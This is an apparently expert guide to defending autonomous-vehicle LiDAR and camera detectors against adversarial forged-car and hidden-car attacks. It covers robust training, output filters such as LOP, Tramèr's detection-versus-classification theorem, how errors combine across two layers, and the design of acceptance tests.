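| Updating | Retrain one small classifier | Retrain and retest every detector | Follows from the design |
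| Informed attacker | LOP removed 41% to 72% of forgeries | The best attack succeeded in 58% to 89% of attempts | Separate experiments |

The table does not show that LOP is better than robust training. Moderate losses of real cars may not show up in LOP's AP figures, and its row for informed attackers covers only forged cars, while the figures for robust training include hiding attacks. Chen and colleagues compared a module directly with a robust detector, RobustDet, but their module only raises alerts, so the test doesn't settle the choice either.

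### Tramèr's test for claims that are too good

Two papers give good reason to doubt any seller's claim that an add-on module offers much better protection than robust training has achieved. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten methods for detecting attacks on image classifiers, and many failed even when the attacker knew nothing about them. Tramèr (2021) makes a more general argument in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*.

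It concerns a classifier that can raise an alarm instead of giving a label. Such a classifier is robust at distance ε for an image x if it meets two conditions. It labels x correctly without an alarm, and for every altered image within ε of x, it either gives the correct label or raises the alarm. Tramèr proves that anyone who has this classifier can build another one that never raises an alarm and labels every altered image within ε/2 correctly. Given an image z, which may be an attacked version of x, the new classifier works as follows:

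1. Run the original classifier on z. If there is no alarm, output its label.
2. If there is an alarm, search all the images within ε/2 of z for one that causes no alarm, and output the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce z. The search in step 2 cannot come back empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of z and causes no alarm. It may find some other image w instead, but w is also close to x:

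distance(x, w) ≤ distance(x, z) + distance(z, w) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The original classifier correctly labels every image within ε of x that triggers no alarm, so its label for w is correct.

The new classifier is impractical because nobody can search all those images efficiently. But it needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A claim to detect attacks of size ε should therefore be about as surprising as a claim to classify attacked images correctly at size ε/2.

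One method Tramèr examined, tested on CIFAR-10, misclassified 5% of clean images, raised false alarms on 20%, and missed 19% of attacks of size 4. Even if these errors never overlapped, it handled 56% of images correctly. By the theorem, a classifier with 56% accuracy under attacks of size 2 should then exist, but the best one known at the time managed only 10%. Either the method was a major breakthrough that its developers hadn't recognized, or the attack used to test it was too weak. Tramèr found that the results reported for 12 of 14 published methods implied a classifier more robust than the state of the art.

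Defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem much better. One defence with an alarm certified 37% of CIFAR-10 images against perturbations of up to 8/255, while one without an alarm certified 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255. An alarm therefore seems to let a defence withstand attacks about twice as large.

A buyer can quickly check a seller's claim about an alert module by halving the claimed attack size and looking up the best robustly trained model against attacks of that size. For an output filter such as LOP, the fair comparison is with a robust detector facing the full-size attack, because when LOP deletes a box, that deletion is its final output.

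### What physical limits change

The proof relies on the triangle inequality, the rule that two steps cannot take you farther than their combined length. Patches break this rule if attacks are measured by patch size, because two small patches at opposite corners of an image do not combine into one slightly larger patch. Tramèr therefore leaves open whether a similar result holds for patches.

The proof may also fail if the attacker's laser is limited in what it can do. Suppose a module reliably detects up to 200 injected points, and the attacker injects 100. The search in step 2 could then change another 100 points, perhaps by deleting them from a real car. An attacker who can only add points could never produce the resulting cloud, so the module's guarantee doesn't cover it. A strong claim against an attacker who can only add points is therefore less suspicious than the same claim against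 one who can also remove them. But some newer spoofers can remove points, so the seller has to show that the assumed limit still holds.

If a module uses a thermal camera that the attacker cannot influence, the theorem still applies, but the classifier whose existence it implies also receives the thermal image. It would not be surprising if that classifier were robust. A large claim is therefore easier to believe when the module has evidence the attacker cannot influence than when it only reanalyses the attacked data.

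### Why two layers protect less than their product

With a robust detector and a filter, a forged car has to get past both:

P(success) = P(detector fooled) × P(filter passes, given detector fooled)

It is tempting to use the filter's average pass rate as the second factor. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 forgeries through both layers separately, with these invented results:

| | Filter passes | Filter rejects | Total |
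|---|---|---|---|
| Detector fooled | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Detector not fooled | 50 | 550 | 600 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The detector accepts 40% of the forgeries and the filter passes 25%. Together they let through 200 forgeries, or 20%, which is twice the 10% expected if their errors were independent. The forgeries that look real enough to fool the detector are also the ones most likely to fool the filter. In the worst case, every forgery that passes the filter would also fool the detector, so 25% would succeed and the detector's robustness would add no protection beyond the filter's.

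Robust training can leave forgeries that are harder for the filter to catch. Suppose it halves the number that fool the detector, from 400 to 200 out of 1,000, but the remaining 200 are so realistic that the filter passes 80% of them. The overall success rate is then 16%, only slightly below the 20% before robust training.

Ordinary errors overlap heavily too. Xu and colleagues trained 20 copies of PointPillars from scratch and compared their errors on clean scans. For an average pair, both copies made 67.5% of the false boxes and 36.4% of the misses that either copy made. If the two copies make equally many errors, each shares about 81% of its own false boxes and 53% of its own missed cars with the other. LOP's errors probably overlap less with a detector's, because LOP is less similar to the detector than another copy would be, but both learn from the same scans and labels.

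Using a different backbone for each layer helps against attacks designed for only one of them. Chen and colleagues designed noise to fool a Faster R-CNN detector with a ResNet-50 backbone. The noise also cut the mAP of RetinaNet with the same backbone from 28.7 to 2.2, but it cut the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a transformer backbone only from 31.8 to 17.0. But when Chen and colleagues attacked a detector and a segmentation model together, the detector's mAP fell from 29.8 to 0.12 and the segmentation model's from 19.8 to 0.37. The clean scores match those of a pair with different backbones, so using different backbones won't by itself stop an attacker who has both models.

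### How losses of real objects add up

Two layers also combine their mistakes on real objects. If the detector misses a share m of them, and the filter deletes a share f of those that the detector finds, the total share lost is

1 − (1 − m)(1 − f) = m + f − m × f

When a robustly trained detector is combined with a filter, the total share of real objects lost is almost the sum of the share the detector misses and the share of found objects the filter deletes, as long as both shares are small. Suppose robust training raises the share of missed objects from 10% to 14%, and the filter deletes 5% of the objects found. Out of 1,000 real objects, the robust detector finds 860 and the filter deletes 43 of those, which leaves 817. The combined system loses 18.3% of real objects, compared with 10% for the original detector alone.

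The filter does less harm when its errors overlap with the detector's. Rejecting a partly hidden car, for example, loses nothing if the detector has already missed it. The builder should therefore measure f on the boxes that the robust detector reports. This value may differ from the original detector's, because retrained detectors seem to place boxes less precisely, and a shifted box changes which pillars LOP counts. LOP's threshold will probably need retuning after every retraining.

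### A purchased detector with no access to its weights

An output filter is the right choice if the main threat is forged cars. If the main threat is hidden cars, the buyer needs an input cleaner or an alert module.

The buyer can also ask the supplier for a more robust version of the detector. To use LOP, the buyer should check that the product provides the raw point cloud as well as the list of boxes. An input cleaner needs the sensor data before it reaches the detector, which a sealed unit may not allow. The buyer also needs labelled scans from its own model of LiDAR, because a filter trained on KITTI may not suit a sensor with a different number of beams.

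An acceptance test for the filter should use 300 forgeries that fool the detector. The attacker should know the filter completely and be able to query the detector and inject as many points into the LiDAR as current spoofers can. If the filter removes at least 170 of the 300, the buyer can be 95% confident that it removes more than half of such forgeries. The contract should also limit how many nearby real objects the filter may delete, with a separate limit for each class. The buyer needs to retest both forgery removal and real-object deletion whenever the supplier updates the detector, since an update changes which forgeries reach the filter.

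### An in-house detector facing hiding attacks

**Choice:** adversarial training on several hiding attacks, together with an input cleaner.

Researchers disagree about how much robust training helps. Zhang and colleagues, who built the fast LiDAR cleaner, call the effect of training marginal, while Xu and colleagues used training to cut the success rate of cardboard hiding attacks from 64.9% to 7.1%. The results probably differ because training works well when the test attack resembles the training attacks. The cleaner can recover most hidden cars, but how well it resists an attacker who knows about it is unknown, and finding hidden pedestrians would still depend on the detector.

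Before ruling out robust training for cameras, the team should measure how much it lowers clean mAP on the team's own data. Lébé and colleagues found that on LARD, a collection of runway images, LipSSD had a clean mAP of 94.8, compared with 95.1 for ordinary SSD. Under a hiding attack, LipSSD scored 47.7 and SSD 16.0. The drop in clean mAP was much larger on everyday photographs with 20 classes.

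The acceptance test should keep at least one hiding method out of training and give the attacker the finished weights and the cleaner. The team should then drive towards hidden cars at 50 km/h. Braking on a wet road takes about 24 metres, and a tracker that needs three scans adds another 4, so steady detection has to begin at least 28 metres away. If it does in 280 of 300 independent approaches, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is above 90%. The team should also rerun the appearing attacks. If forged cars now succeed more often, as they did after Xu and colleagues trained on cardboard hiding, the system needs an output filter as well.

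### A fleet that needs a fix before the next retraining

**Choice:** an output filter now, if the attacks forge cars, and a fresh decision once the retrained detector is ready.

LOP trains quickly, and engineers can switch it off without changing the detector. At first, they should only log the boxes it would delete. A hundred cars, each driving for ten hours, produce 36 million scans in total, enough to find real objects that the filter rejects many times in a row. When engineers let LOP delete boxes, they should start with only car boxes, because the known attacks on the fleet forge cars and LOP is less reliable on pedestrians.

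Before accepting the filter, the engineers should replay recordings of the actual attacks and count how many forged cars still reach the planner. They should also check the logs for any real car within 20 metres that the filter would have removed from the tracker's output. The filter must finish on time at crowded junctions, and the engineers must be able to turn it off remotely.

When the retrained detector arrives, the team should test it and the old detector, each with and without the filter, on the same attacks and clean drives. This would also provide the direct comparison missing from published research. If the retrained detector stops nearly as many forgeries alone as it does with the filter, the team should remove the filter, because it would still be deleting some real cars.
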